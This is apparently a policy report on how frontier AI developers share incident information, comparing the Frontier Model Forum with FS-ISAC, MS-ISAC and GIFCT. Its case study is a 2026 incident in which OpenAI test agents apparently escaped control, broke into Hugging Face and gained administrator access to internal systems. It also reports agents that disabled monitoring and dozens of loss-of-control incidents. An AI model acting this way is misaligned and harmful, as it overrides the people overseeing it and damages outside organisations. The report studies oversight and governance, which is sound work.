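California decided that its AI law, SB 53, did not require a report of the break-in. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. Mission Local explains that the duty applies to a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, injury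 or death. This incident began in an evaluation, and nobody has reported an injury. The decision is still surprising. State officials evidently read the law more narrowly than the law firm WilmerHale, whose summary, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), includes a material risk of losing control of a system among the reportable events.

With a lower threshold, the state would have learned of the break-in, but others might not have. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public-records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That list does not include other AI developers or the companies an incident has harmed.

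On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He is asking the court to make OpenAI change its conduct, surrender any profits from that conduct, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

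According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The allegation has not been tested in court, and the numbers depend on what counts as losing control. If the numbers are right, OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed only about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators.

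### What a host would have had to do

The Frontier Model Forum had no visible part in these events. As of September 2026, its *Publications* page listed no statement, brief or testimony about the break-in. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and JFrog, but not the Forum. The Forum's channel is confidential, so it may still have relayed messages or convened its members in private.

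The best time for a host to act was before the break-in. The agreement's categories include model autonomy and offensive hacking, so OpenAI could have told the other five members in late May or June that its agents were getting online and communicating without permission. The warning might well have been useful to them, since Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed cases of their own systems gaining unauthorised access to outside organisations. But someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise that the behaviour mattered beyond the one server. A host could have made this more likely by regularly asking technical staff at each company about specific kinds of misbehaviour, instead of waiting for their managers to send a report.

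OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face during the attack, because nobody at OpenAI had connected the agents to Hugging Face. A host could have helped with the next step, identifying the attacker. When the companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its evidence. If it had sent such evidence to a host on 16 July, and the host had shown it to every frontier developer, OpenAI might have recognised its server several days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have stopped the agents before 19 July, when they gained administrator access to part of its own research systems.

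The Forum's published terms provide no way for a non-member to send such a query or for a member to warn a non-member. The companies managed without a host because both had capable security teams and OpenAI was already a customer. The moderators of a small website would have had more trouble finding the right person to call and might not have known that an AI agent was responsible.

Hugging Face also needed practical help analysing the attack. It tried to use leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*. It fell back on open models that it could run itself. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face's security team access under a programme for trusted defenders. A host could arrange such access in advance, so that a verified victim gets a suitable model within hours from whichever developer can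 provide one. The Forum's members are unusually well placed to offer this, and it would require no one to admit fault.

The Forum's agreement best covers the step of alerting other developers. OpenAI did much of this publicly by announcing the incident, presenting it at the Black Hat security conference and publishing the technical report. It also reported the package server's flaws to JFrog so that they could be fixed for everyone. It is not known whether the other members received the details earlier through the Forum.

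On 27 July, Nvidia and more than 30 other companies responded by launching another industry body, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to build and share open-source defensive tools, as RTHK reported in *Tech giants launch AI security alliance after attack* (2026). Hugging Face and Microsoft were among the founders, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not. The victim and the developer responsible were therefore in separate industry bodies, and Microsoft was in both.

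The remaining steps are to commission an inquiry and publish its findings even if the member objects. The Forum's published terms provide for neither. OpenAI arranged the inquiry itself, and no outsider could have released findings that OpenAI wanted to redact. A host would have needed a prior agreement that let it choose the investigators, set their questions and preserve the evidence. The agreement could still have let OpenAI ask for trade secrets and unpatched flaws to be redacted, with someone independent of the company deciding disputes.

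### Should outside investigation be compulsory?

GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends extending reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would cover cases like this one. Developers would have to make their agents easier to identify and preserve specified data. Both requirements address problems that arose here. Hugging Face could not at first tell whose agents had attacked it, and Wijk and colleagues found that most of their transcripts were missing small parts of the record and none gave the times of individual actions.

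There is a good case for leaving disclosure and outside inquiries to companies. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, told the public the next day, and agreed to an outside inquiry eight days after that, though no law required it to. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. A company under compulsion might have handed over documents through its lawyers instead of letting nine researchers talk freely. OpenAI's report also included embarrassing facts, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue.

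But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its evidence pointed to one of OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. OpenAI was less forthcoming about the German wiki, whose owners had made no such announcement. The Hugging Face case is therefore weak evidence that companies will voluntarily disclose incidents that nobody else has noticed. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, arguing that the incident should end the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives can replace government oversight.

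Compulsory investigation seems justified for incidents this serious, mainly because the voluntary inquiry could not examine why OpenAI had missed or dismissed the warnings. An investigator with legal powers could have interviewed the staff who made those decisions. The main risk is that companies will look less hard for problems or record less if their findings can be used against them. This worry is reasonable, since Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's own publications about agents that disabled monitoring. GovAI proposes to test safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. These would have to protect reporting without excusing the conduct that caused the harm.

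GovAI also wants developers to plan fixes, someone to check that they carry them out, and the lessons to reach the whole industry. A member-funded host could do much of the work of spreading the lessons without any power to compel evidence, if it also sent them to companies like Hugging Face.

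## The financial sector's sharing centre, FS-ISAC

Banks have used the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a member-funded host, to warn one another about attacks since it opened in 1999. It has the same 501(c)(6) tax status as the Frontier Model Forum and about 17 times the revenue, so it gives a good idea of what such a host can become with time, money and a large membership.

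### How a club of large firms opened up

A group of the largest financial companies founded the centre, according to American Banker's *Security as an Issue for Small Banks*. For its first four years it served only firms of that size. The U.S. Treasury complained that it served only 56 institutions, "albeit 56 of the biggest ones".

In 2003 the U.S. Treasury paid $2 million to upgrade the centre's technology and widen its membership. It called this a one-time expense and expected members' fees to cover all costs by the end of the 2005 financial year. Basic membership became free, while the other levels cost $750, $10,000 and $50,000 a year. CU Times' *FS/ISAC a Good Deal for Financial Services Security* (2004) listed what credit unions would get for free, including critical alerts by email for up to two contacts, a portal for reporting incidents anonymously, and the chance to take part in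 quick member polls.

By August 2016 FS-ISAC had over 7,000 members, more than 3,200 of whom had joined since January 2014. Its chief executive gave most of the credit for this growth to federal regulators, who had recommended membership to the banks and credit unions they oversee (CU Times, *FS-ISAC Chief Addresses Information Sharing at Virtual Cybersecurity Conference*, 2016). FS-ISAC had attracted 56 firms in four years when it was funded by dues alone, and thousands more joined after the government had paid for better technology and regulators had encouraged firms to join.

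FS-ISAC reported nearly 7,000 member firms in 2020, but its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) gives "more than 5,000", in 75 countries. FS-ISAC has not explained the drop, which could reflect bank mergers, departures or a different way of counting.

### Dues, tiers and votes

FS-ISAC sets dues by a firm's exposure to cyber risk, using measures such as assets, revenue and the number of customers for whom it clears payments or trades. It doesn't publish the current amounts. Its tax return for 2024, reproduced in Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc*, shows revenue of $50.9 million, up from $4.1 million in 2011, and spending of $45.9 million. Nearly all the revenue came from the centre's services and none from grants. Even if dues made up all the revenue, the average firm would have paid only about $10,000.

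The nine tiers determine how much a member receives and whether it can vote. The table combines information from the tax return and FS-ISAC's 2025 benefits chart.

| Tier | User licences for the alert platform | Regular regional threat calls | Vote in board elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (the highest) | Unlimited | Yes | Yes |
| 1 to 4 | 100, 75, 50 and 25 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 6 to 8 | 4, 3 and 1 | No | No |

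Members in the lower tiers can sit on the board but cannot vote in board elections, and no member can overrule the board's decisions. According to FS-ISAC's *Board of Directors*, 16 of the 17 directors work for member firms, including JPMorganChase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. The other is FS-ISAC's interim chief executive, John Denning, who previously spent more than 13 years at Bank of America. Insurers, stock exchanges and payment companies also have directors on the board, as does at least one much smaller bank, Union Bank & Trust. The big firms therefore have the most influence, but a single company would find this board harder to control than a board of six.

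Despite its breadth, FS-ISAC spent $13.5 million more than it took in between 2018 and 2021, and at the end of 2020 it owed more than it owned. It has since recovered, and at the end of 2024 it held net assets of $21.3 million, enough to cover more than five months of spending.

### From one bank's report to everyone's alert

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in force since 2022, set out what happens when, for example, a bank's security staff discover that criminals are emailing employees a link to a fake login page for a payment supplier.

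The bank can post the details on the Share alert platform, send them to FS-ISAC's analysts, or use a members' email list. It chooses a Traffic Light Protocol label to limit further distribution. If it doesn't choose one, FS-ISAC treats the information as amber.

Software then checks that the sender is genuine and extracts the *indicators of compromise*, technical traces that other firms can look for in their own systems, such as the fake page's address. It compares these with commercial databases and earlier reports. An analyst also assesses the submission.

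FS-ISAC publishes the alert without the bank's name unless the bank explicitly agrees to reveal it. The alert goes to groups defined by region, membership tier or common interest. Firms with an automated feed can load the address straight into their defences, which matters if the criminals are about to attack another bank in the same way. In a crisis, FS-ISAC may also contact members directly.

Under FS-ISAC's version of the amber label, a recipient may share an alert outside the firm only with service providers contractually bound to keep it confidential. Firms that leave FS-ISAC must still observe the amber and red restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum has published no equivalent rule for departing members.

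Anonymity can help a nervous sender, but it can also discourage others from sharing. Denise Anderson, who now runs the health sector's sharing centre, told a conference that in FS-ISAC's early days banks were reluctant to put their names to information, and that this made others reluctant to share. "When they actually saw who was sharing, they shared more," Anderson said (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). This is one participant's recollection, but it is encouraging for frontier AI developers, who are so few that they could hardly stay anonymous.

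### What sharing changed

In 2012, hackers linked to Iran launched distributed denial of service attacks on US banks, flooding their websites with traffic from many computers at once. They hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it had the same name as a large institution. Anderson recalled that the attack "took them down hard", and that FS-ISAC members sent staff to the bank to help it restart operations.

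Sharing gave the small bank skilled labour that it might not have found by itself in an emergency. The centre contributed a network of people who already knew one another, and they helped with incident response as much as with information. But Anderson's account is a success story told by the head of another sharing centre, and it does not show whether alerts shortened the disruption at the large banks or what would have happened to the small bank without help.

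In one case from the 2025 review, two FS-ISAC reports about North Koreans posing as IT workers enabled a member to identify someone who had applied for 12 of its developer and engineering jobs. Another member said it had learned of a data breach at an outside company through FS-ISAC and had acted before the news appeared online. FS-ISAC chose these examples to promote itself, and it gives no figures for how many alerts members found useful or how quickly they arrived. Still, identifying the applicant is a specific result of a kind that the Frontier Model Forum has not published.

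### Who is left out

FS-ISAC admits regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Security companies can take part under separate agreements, but those that sell security products can't use the members' alert and chat platforms.

American banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can instead enrol as "critical notification only" participants, who receive warnings that are critical to the sector but cannot use the platforms. The operating rules don't give a price, so these warnings may still be free, as the alerts were in 2004, or FS-ISAC may now charge for them. FS-ISAC leaves this option out of its 2025 chart of benefits, which starts at tier 8.

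FS-ISAC would pass the admission test for these small firms if the notices are free, because the arrangement exists before an emergency and delivers warnings while they are still useful. It does less for everyone else. A hospital that faces the same attackers depends on FS-ISAC to pass the warning to the health sector's centre. FS-ISAC says that sharing centres exchange information with one another, but information labelled amber must stay within the membership. The rules contain no procedure for alerting an organisation that belongs to no centre.

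Suppliers are a closer match for AI developers, since a failure at one technology company can harm many banks. In 2025 FS-ISAC's new chief executive met more than 200 members and partners, whose greatest concern was the growing risk from critical technology providers. FS-ISAC began holding calls within hours of an incident being announced to give members first-hand information and advice on limiting the damage. It also has direct channels to important suppliers, including Google Cloud. At least one member of the Frontier Model Forum therefore belongs to a company that can already quickly reach thousands of financial firms.

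### Keeping officials at a distance

FS-ISAC exchanges information with governments but generally keeps regulators out of its members' channels. A regulator's staff may take part only if FS-ISAC specifically authorises them, for instance because they protect the agency's own systems. Central banks and supervisors have a separate forum, which FS-ISAC manages under its *CERES Operating Rules*.

FS-ISAC has two liaisons with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and two with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The liaisons bring official warnings to members. Information from a bank can go to the agencies only with that bank's explicit permission and without its name.

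Banks have a legal reason to keep this distance. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses frontier AI to help find and fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The Treasury helps run it (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, 2026). AI developers have similar worries about giving information to agencies. FS-ISAC's consent rule is one way to reassure them, but it also lets the source of a report keep a serious danger from officials who could warn others.

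### What the public sees

FS-ISAC's members wrote more than 20 public documents in 2025. The three that FS-ISAC highlights give general guidance on AI risks, preventing online fraud, and moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Only members can read the alerts, attacker profiles, and analysis of trends in the incidents they report.

The public guidance has some practical value. FS-ISAC says one firm used the fraud framework to trace and stop attacks that had each cost its clients six- or seven-figure sums. FS-ISAC does not name the firm, even though it is reporting a success.

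FS-ISAC does not meet the publication test. Its confidentiality rules forbid recipients from sharing confidential information with third parties without the source's written permission, and they set no expiry date for this requirement. Nothing in the rules lets staff publish a finding over a member's objection.

The centre also has a reason to avoid alarming the public. Communications executives from firms in the top two tiers can join its Media Response Team, which coordinates messages to the press in a crisis "to preserve confidence in the global financial system". This is a sensible aim in banking, where a rumour can cause a bank to fail if frightened customers withdraw their money. But it also makes FS-ISAC unlikely to publish a report on how a large bank neglected its security.

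### Discipline for saying too much

FS-ISAC's operating rules expressly provide for expulsion only if a member uses the centre to discuss prices or business plans, organise boycotts or otherwise break competition law. The board reviews any such violation and may end the firm's membership and keep the rest of its annual fee. The membership agreement may add other grounds for expulsion.

This rule penalises firms for sharing the wrong things, but no operating rule penalises them for sharing too little. Members submit incidents voluntarily, so a bank that hides a serious failure from the others breaks no operating rule, and FS-ISAC has no stated right to demand the bank's records.

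The 2025 review mentions no suspension or expulsion. If FS-ISAC did expel a large bank, the public might never hear of it, because disputes go to binding arbitration and neither side may reveal that the arbitration exists unless the other consents or the law requires it. The board's power to discipline members could still influence them even if it were used in secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether the board would use it against JPMorganChase or only against a small credit union.

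Money is a smaller obstacle. If a top member paid $500,000 a year, for instance, its departure would cost FS-ISAC about 1% of revenue. Losing that member's information would matter more, particularly if other large banks also left. FS-ISAC can therefore afford to pass the discipline test, but it has not shown that it has the powers or the will to do so.

### The large banks' own centre

In October 2016, eight large US banks formed the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FSARC). They were JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, State Street and BNY Mellon. FS-ISAC set up the centre and initially provided its infrastructure, but FSARC had its own membership criteria, funding and governance, according to CyberScoop's *Big banks form new cyber resilience center*. Executives from Bank of America and JPMorgan led it at first.

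The banks wanted a separate body to study *systemic risk*, the danger that trouble at one institution will spread through the financial system. That work requires detailed knowledge of how the largest banks depend on one another, which they could hardly circulate to thousands of firms. The membership criterion came from the Department of Homeland Security, which had designated all eight banks as infrastructure whose failure in a cyberattack could cause regional or national catastrophe. FS-ISAC expected other designated firms to join.

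Small banks had some reason to worry that the most capable banks might save their best analysis for one another and leave FS-ISAC with the routine alerts. FS-ISAC's chief of staff told CyberScoop that the two centres were making "a very conscious effort" to distribute FSARC's products to all FS-ISAC members. That would address the concern if they kept to it, but it was a statement of intent, and FSARC controlled its own work.

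In October 2020 FSARC separated from FS-ISAC and became the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), whose first members were to come from finance and energy. FS-ISAC's *FSARC to become ARC and expand focus on resiliency* (2020) promised only that the two organisations would keep working together "where appropriate", and did not repeat the promise about distribution.

FS-ISAC's revenue fell by almost a fifth between 2019 and 2021. FSARC's departure may have contributed, but so may the pandemic, which stopped conferences. By 2022 revenue was well above its earlier peak. The big banks also remain involved in FS-ISAC, and four of FSARC's eight founders have executives on its board today.

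FSARC therefore looks more like a reasonable division of work than a breakaway by dominant funders, at least in its first years. The large banks added a group for themselves to an organisation that already served the rest of the sector. The frontier AI developers have so far built only a group for themselves, without a wider organisation to serve other firms.

### How far the example applies to AI

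FS-ISAC has more than 5,000 members, which gives it anonymity and reach that the Frontier Model Forum, with six members, cannot get by copying its rules. The Forum could gain some of that reach by sending warnings to FS-ISAC and its counterparts in other sectors, which already have contacts at the firms an AI incident might hurt. This would require few resources, but each warning would need a label that permits sharing with those firms.

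The usual threat also differs. FS-ISAC's members mostly report fraud, phishing and intrusions by outsiders, while an AI developer may have to report incidents caused by its own models. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that tests at three developers and at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, have led to models targeting outside systems without authorisation. FS-ISAC invites members to share lessons from their own incidents, but it has published no figures on how often they do.

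Finally, banks have supervisors, who helped FS-ISAC gain members but don't depend on it to find out about serious failures. Under a rule that the US banking agencies adopted in 2021, a bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer-security incident. Examiners can then ask for records and order changes. FS-ISAC can safely promise its members confidentiality because regulators hold them to account. The same promise would be riskier in AI, where a developer could tell the host about a serious incident and have no duty to tell anyone else. California, for example, decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below its reporting threshold.

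## The state and local governments' sharing centre after it began charging fees

In 2025 the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns US state, local, tribal and territorial governments about cyberattacks, began charging for membership that had been free for about 20 years. FS-ISAC had earlier gained thousands of members after making its basic tier free. The change at MS-ISAC is unusually direct evidence of how dues affect inclusion, because the host and its services stayed largely the same.

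The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs MS-ISAC. On 6 March 2025 the federal government cancelled its funding for ten categories of MS-ISAC's work, including threat analysis and incident response, according to the non-profit's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. The non-profit temporarily paid for this work itself and introduced fees on 23 June. The remaining federal money ended on 30 September.

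### What membership costs

An organisation can join by itself, or a state can buy a membership that covers every eligible public body within its borders. Some states have paid for their own agencies only. The Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* gives these annual fees:

| Membership | Size | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| Single organisation, lowest tier | Budget under $25 million | Up to $1,495 |
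| Single organisation, highest tier | Budget over $1 billion | $29,995 |
| Statewide, lowest tier | Under 1 million people | $175,000 |
| Statewide, large state | 15 to 25 million people | $850,000 |

Larger governments pay higher fees, but the fees are a smaller share of their budgets. A town with a budget of $500,000 could pay $1,495, or 0.3% of its budget, which is about 100 times the share that a county with a $1 billion budget would pay. The town's fee is still far less than the cost of hiring an analyst.

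Organisations in the lowest tier can ask for a free first year if they cannot afford the fee. In June 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that 254 of the 1,592 organisations in this tier were receiving free or discounted membership. John Gilligan, who heads the Center for Internet Security, would not say how long the non-profit would keep subsidising the centre.

### Counting the members

MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day it lost its federal funding. By June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%.

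| | When federal funding ended | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
| Other organisations that joined by themselves | 18,518 | About 2,700 |
| Other organisations enrolled through a state | None | 2,895 |
| Total | 18,574 | 5,618 |

The Center for Internet Security also says that statewide memberships cover close to 28,000 organisations, "far surpassing" the old peak of just over 19,000 members. This compares organisations that may enrol with ones that had enrolled. MS-ISAC's *Membership Agreement* (2026) requires a local body covered by its state to accept the terms before it becomes a member, and only about a tenth of those eligible seem to have done this by June.

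The centre's managers describe the trend as growth. In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, Carlos Kizzee, the non-profit's senior vice president for MS-ISAC strategy, called passing 5,000 members in the first half of 2026 "a powerful affirmation" of the centre's role. Membership had grown, counting from zero when fees began, but it was still less than a third of its earlier level.

Many states' new budgets took effect on 1 July 2026, and the Center for Internet Security hoped they would include its fees. It does not appear to have published a membership total since then, so it is unclear whether states that left for lack of time or money have come back. Other states may have left since, such as Kansas, which had paid for coverage only through September 2026, according to Government Technology.

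### Who left and why

Washington State left the centre because of a budget deficit. A spokesperson for its technology agency told Cybersecurity Dive that nearly 500 local bodies had lost "a shared operating picture" of the threats they face as a result. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was not worth the price. Colorado and Michigan also left. Connecticut found the money but was unsure it could keep doing so.

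The timing made things worse for Mississippi, whose chief information security officer said the new fees arrived after the state's budgeting cycle, as StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) reported. State and local governments also could not use federal cybersecurity grants, an obvious alternative, to pay for membership.

In June 2026 FEMA, the federal emergency agency, said that governments could use grants to buy individual services from the centre but not a membership that bundled services, because FEMA could not tell whether the price was reasonable (StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services*). The non-profit later announced, in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that governments could use the grants for membership. The change may help in the short term, but the main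 grant programme is in its final year.

Thousands of local governments neither paid nor cancelled. MS-ISAC kept serving many of them for months and only began removing them in about May 2026, starting with those that used few of its services. Some of the lost members had probably gained little from belonging, so the drop in membership overstates the loss of protection.

### How much of the fall was due to price

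Statewide memberships are free for the local bodies they cover, which allows a rough comparison between organisations that had to pay and those that did not. The states that bought them had 38% of the US population. If the old members were spread across the country in proportion to population, about 7,100 were in those states and 11,500 elsewhere. By June 2026, enrolment through a state had reached about 41% of the estimated old membership in the covered states. Elsewhere, where organisations had to pay for themselves, membership was at most about 23% of the estimated old number.

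These percentages depend on a crude assumption, and states that pay for everyone may also be better at persuading local officials to enrol. But the percentages suggest that the price kept many organisations out, and that the need to sign up again also lost the centre a large share of members, even where membership was free. Robert Beach, a city technology chief on the centre's executive committee, had feared both problems in August 2025, telling *The Big Shift* that poorly resourced organisations might be unable to pay or might not know that membership was available.

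The fees plausibly hit the smallest governments hardest. In a 2024 survey, 80% of local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees, and 35% met a benchmark for good security practice, compared with 46% of states (StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026)). An organisation with one overworked technician needs outside warnings more than a state with its own security centre does. However, MS-ISAC has not published a breakdown of its lost members by size. John Matelski of the National Association of Counties told Cybersecurity Dive that larger counties were struggling with the fees too, and that this "isn't a big-versus-small issue".

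The short notice makes it hard to say how many organisations would have stayed away with two years to plan. The membership figures also don't show whether those that left suffered more attacks. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA was shrinking at the same time, so even a clear rise in successful attacks would have had more than one possible cause.

### What happened to the data

The loss of members has had little effect on the data MS-ISAC collects. In June 2026 it was receiving data from roughly 400,000 computers and other devices with security software, thousands of users of a service that blocks malicious websites, and nearly 1,100 sensors that watch networks for intruders. All three numbers had fallen slightly.

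Gilligan said the centre was getting threat information as good as before and publishing a wider range of reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* gives some reasons why this could be true. Members had bought most of the network sensors themselves, and the federal government had funded only about 200. Analysts had found that certain federal sources supplied over 35% of the incoming data, but on average less than 2% of the data from those sources was both unique and shareable. Staff cuts harmed the centre's analysis at first, but the paper says automation and fewer requests from federal agencies made up for this.

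State officials and outside experts were much more worried. Colin Ahern, New York State's director of security and intelligence, warned that the federal withdrawal would "shrink visibility" and reduce information sharing. Sarah Powazek, who runs a public-interest cybersecurity programme at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that an attack can shut down schools and water systems.

Both sides could be right, because Gilligan was describing the intelligence that members receive, while the critics were mostly concerned about the governments that no longer receive it. The Center for Internet Security has a financial interest in selling memberships, and its figures measure how much data comes in, not how many attacks its warnings prevent. The critics offered no measurements of the harm.

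The data may shrink further. MS-ISAC lets non-members keep sensors and other paid services until their contracts end, but only members can renew. If the departed governments were the main source of evidence about attacks on small towns, the centre could notice such attacks later than it used to, even with plenty of data overall.

### What outsiders still receive

MS-ISAC gives non-members some warnings for free. It typically puts its security advisories online within 72 hours of emailing them to members. It publishes fuller reports after about two weeks, once staff have removed restricted material. A free automated feed lists technical traces of attacks, but only those from open sources or those the centre no longer actively sees in members' cases.

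An advisory about a software flaw can still be useful three days later, but the feed is much less useful against an attack in progress, since outsiders may get the traces only after the attackers have moved on. The listed benefits for paying members include round-the-clock access to the centre's analysts, help with incidents as resources allow, and alerts when an organisation's passwords turn up in a breach. A town that has left might need the password alerts most, because it may not know that anything is wrong.

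In February 2026 Kizzee said that a new free programme, MS-ISAC Connect, would let any eligible government meet its peers and see any data the centre generates, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’*. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership* page describes the programme more modestly, as a "first look" at the community and its awareness resources. Kizzee also hoped to find a way to give non-paying governments extra help when they needed it, but the details were unsettled.

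MS-ISAC does better than the Frontier Model Forum on the admission test. But it passes only in part, because its general warnings reach non-members late and it has not published a commitment to alert a particular non-member that is in danger.

### Votes, reports and the power of those who pay

At MS-ISAC, unlike FS-ISAC, voting rights do not depend on how much a member pays. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Charter* gives each state, county or tribe one voting member and reserves places on the 16-seat executive committee for counties, a city, schools and tribal governments. In August 2025 the committee let its members keep their seats until 30 September 2026 even if their organisations had not paid. A board of volunteers is now rewriting the charter for the paid model, so these protections may change.

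The committee only advises the Center for Internet Security, so the host's staff have some independence from the members. They appear to have less independence in what they may publish. When a report on election security uses a member's most restricted data, the centre's membership terms let the member remove that data if it and the centre cannot agree on the wording. The centre therefore does not meet the publication test for those reports.

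MS-ISAC only partly meets the discipline test. It can end a membership on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and it could probably survive losing any single state's fee, but it has no evident power to investigate a member. The federal government was not a member, but its withdrawal had the same effect as losing a dominant funder. The Center for Internet Security spent about $1 million a month supporting MS-ISAC in 2025 and still had to cut staff.

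Statewide membership makes towns dependent on the state that pays for them. A town loses its good standing if its state stops paying, and it must authorise MS-ISAC to give the state certain data with the town's name attached. A state can use the data to help towns in trouble, and a North Dakota official told StateScoop they wanted to see how local governments had scored in the centre's security reviews. But a town may be less frank if its report also goes to the government that controls part of its budget.

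### Small participants in AI

Unlike towns, AI start-ups can raise prices or find investors. A fee of $1,495 would deter few of them, but equal dues of about $500,000, which the Frontier Model Forum's accounts suggest, would deter nearly all. Small companies may also lack the staff to read alerts and answer questions, which a discount would not solve.

Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download and run, range from very large companies to volunteer groups with no revenue. Dues would mainly exclude the volunteer groups. That could cause harm, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded and so needs to hear about a dangerous flaw before release.

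*Academic groups* often depend on grants with fixed budgets and rules about what the money can buy. FEMA's objection to bundled fees shows how such rules can block even a willing member, so an AI host that wanted universities to join would do well to price its services separately or charge universities nothing. The host would also benefit from their research, which it could miss if they stayed out. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak and has no access to the host may report it elsewhere, whereas MS-ISAC could lose thousands of members and keep most of its data because the sensors stayed in place.

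Companies that deploy others' models most resemble the local governments, because they are numerous, many have little security expertise, and they rely on technology they did not build. If most had to enrol themselves, many probably never would. Large developers could pay for their customers' memberships, as states do for towns. But a hospital might hesitate to report harm caused by a model if the model's developer paid for the hospital's membership and could see the hospital's name on the report.

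Some local governments now deploy AI themselves. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot in which state and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. If one of these tools malfunctioned, MS-ISAC would be well placed to alert the other participants. A town that had left the centre but used the same tool might have to wait for a public advisory.

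## The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) resembles the Frontier Model Forum more closely than the sharing centres for banks and towns do. The rival technology companies Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to stop terrorists from using their services, and funded and governed it themselves. In September 2019, six months after a gunman livestreamed an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, the companies announced that GIFCT would become an independent non-profit with its own staff, according to GIFCT's *About*. GIFCT (2026) reported that it had 44 member companies by November 2026.

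GIFCT's *Governance* lists permanent board seats for Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and YouTube, which Google owns. Meta, Microsoft and Google also have directors at the Frontier Model Forum. GIFCT's record is therefore fairly good evidence of how these companies behave when a competitor wants to join, or when a fellow founder stops meeting the standards they set for others. GIFCT is a 501(c)(3) organisation, not a business league, but company employees fill every voting seat on its board.

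### Fingerprints of terrorist material

GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of *hashes*, numbers that serve as digital fingerprints. When a member finds a video of an attack on its site, its software computes a hash, which can't be used to rebuild the video. If the video meets GIFCT's criteria, the company adds the hash to the database without any information about the user who posted it. When someone uploads a copy to another member's site, that member's software computes the same hash, finds the match and flags the upload for a human reviewer. That company then decides under its own rules whether to remove the video.

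According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, representing about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. That is an average of almost six hashes per item, presumably because edited copies of a video produce different hashes.

At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT added material from attackers who film or livestream their violence, and it later added their manifestos. Companies can now also label material by what it does, such as glorifying an attack or recruiting for a group, regardless of who made it.

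GIFCT also has an Incident Response Framework for alerting members while an attack is in the news, which it activated 14 times in 2025. If the attacker has filmed the violence, GIFCT's board must formally decide whether to begin sharing hashes of the footage, so the companies' representatives take part in decisions about individual emergencies as well as general policy. GIFCT then notifies members and the relevant governments. It publishes the place, date and type of every activation, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has not published even a count of what its members share.

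Hashes let a company warn its rivals without sending them terrorist propaganda or private data. AI developers have no equivalent for most of their incidents. An attacker can reword a jailbreak to avoid a match, and an agent that escapes its controls leaves logs rather than a file that other companies can look for. GIFCT has met a similar limit, because terrorists increasingly move between services and a hash doesn't identify the accounts or links they use. Investigators at its member companies asked for ways to share other signals, so GIFCT drafted a new confidentiality agreement, which it expected to adopt in 2026.

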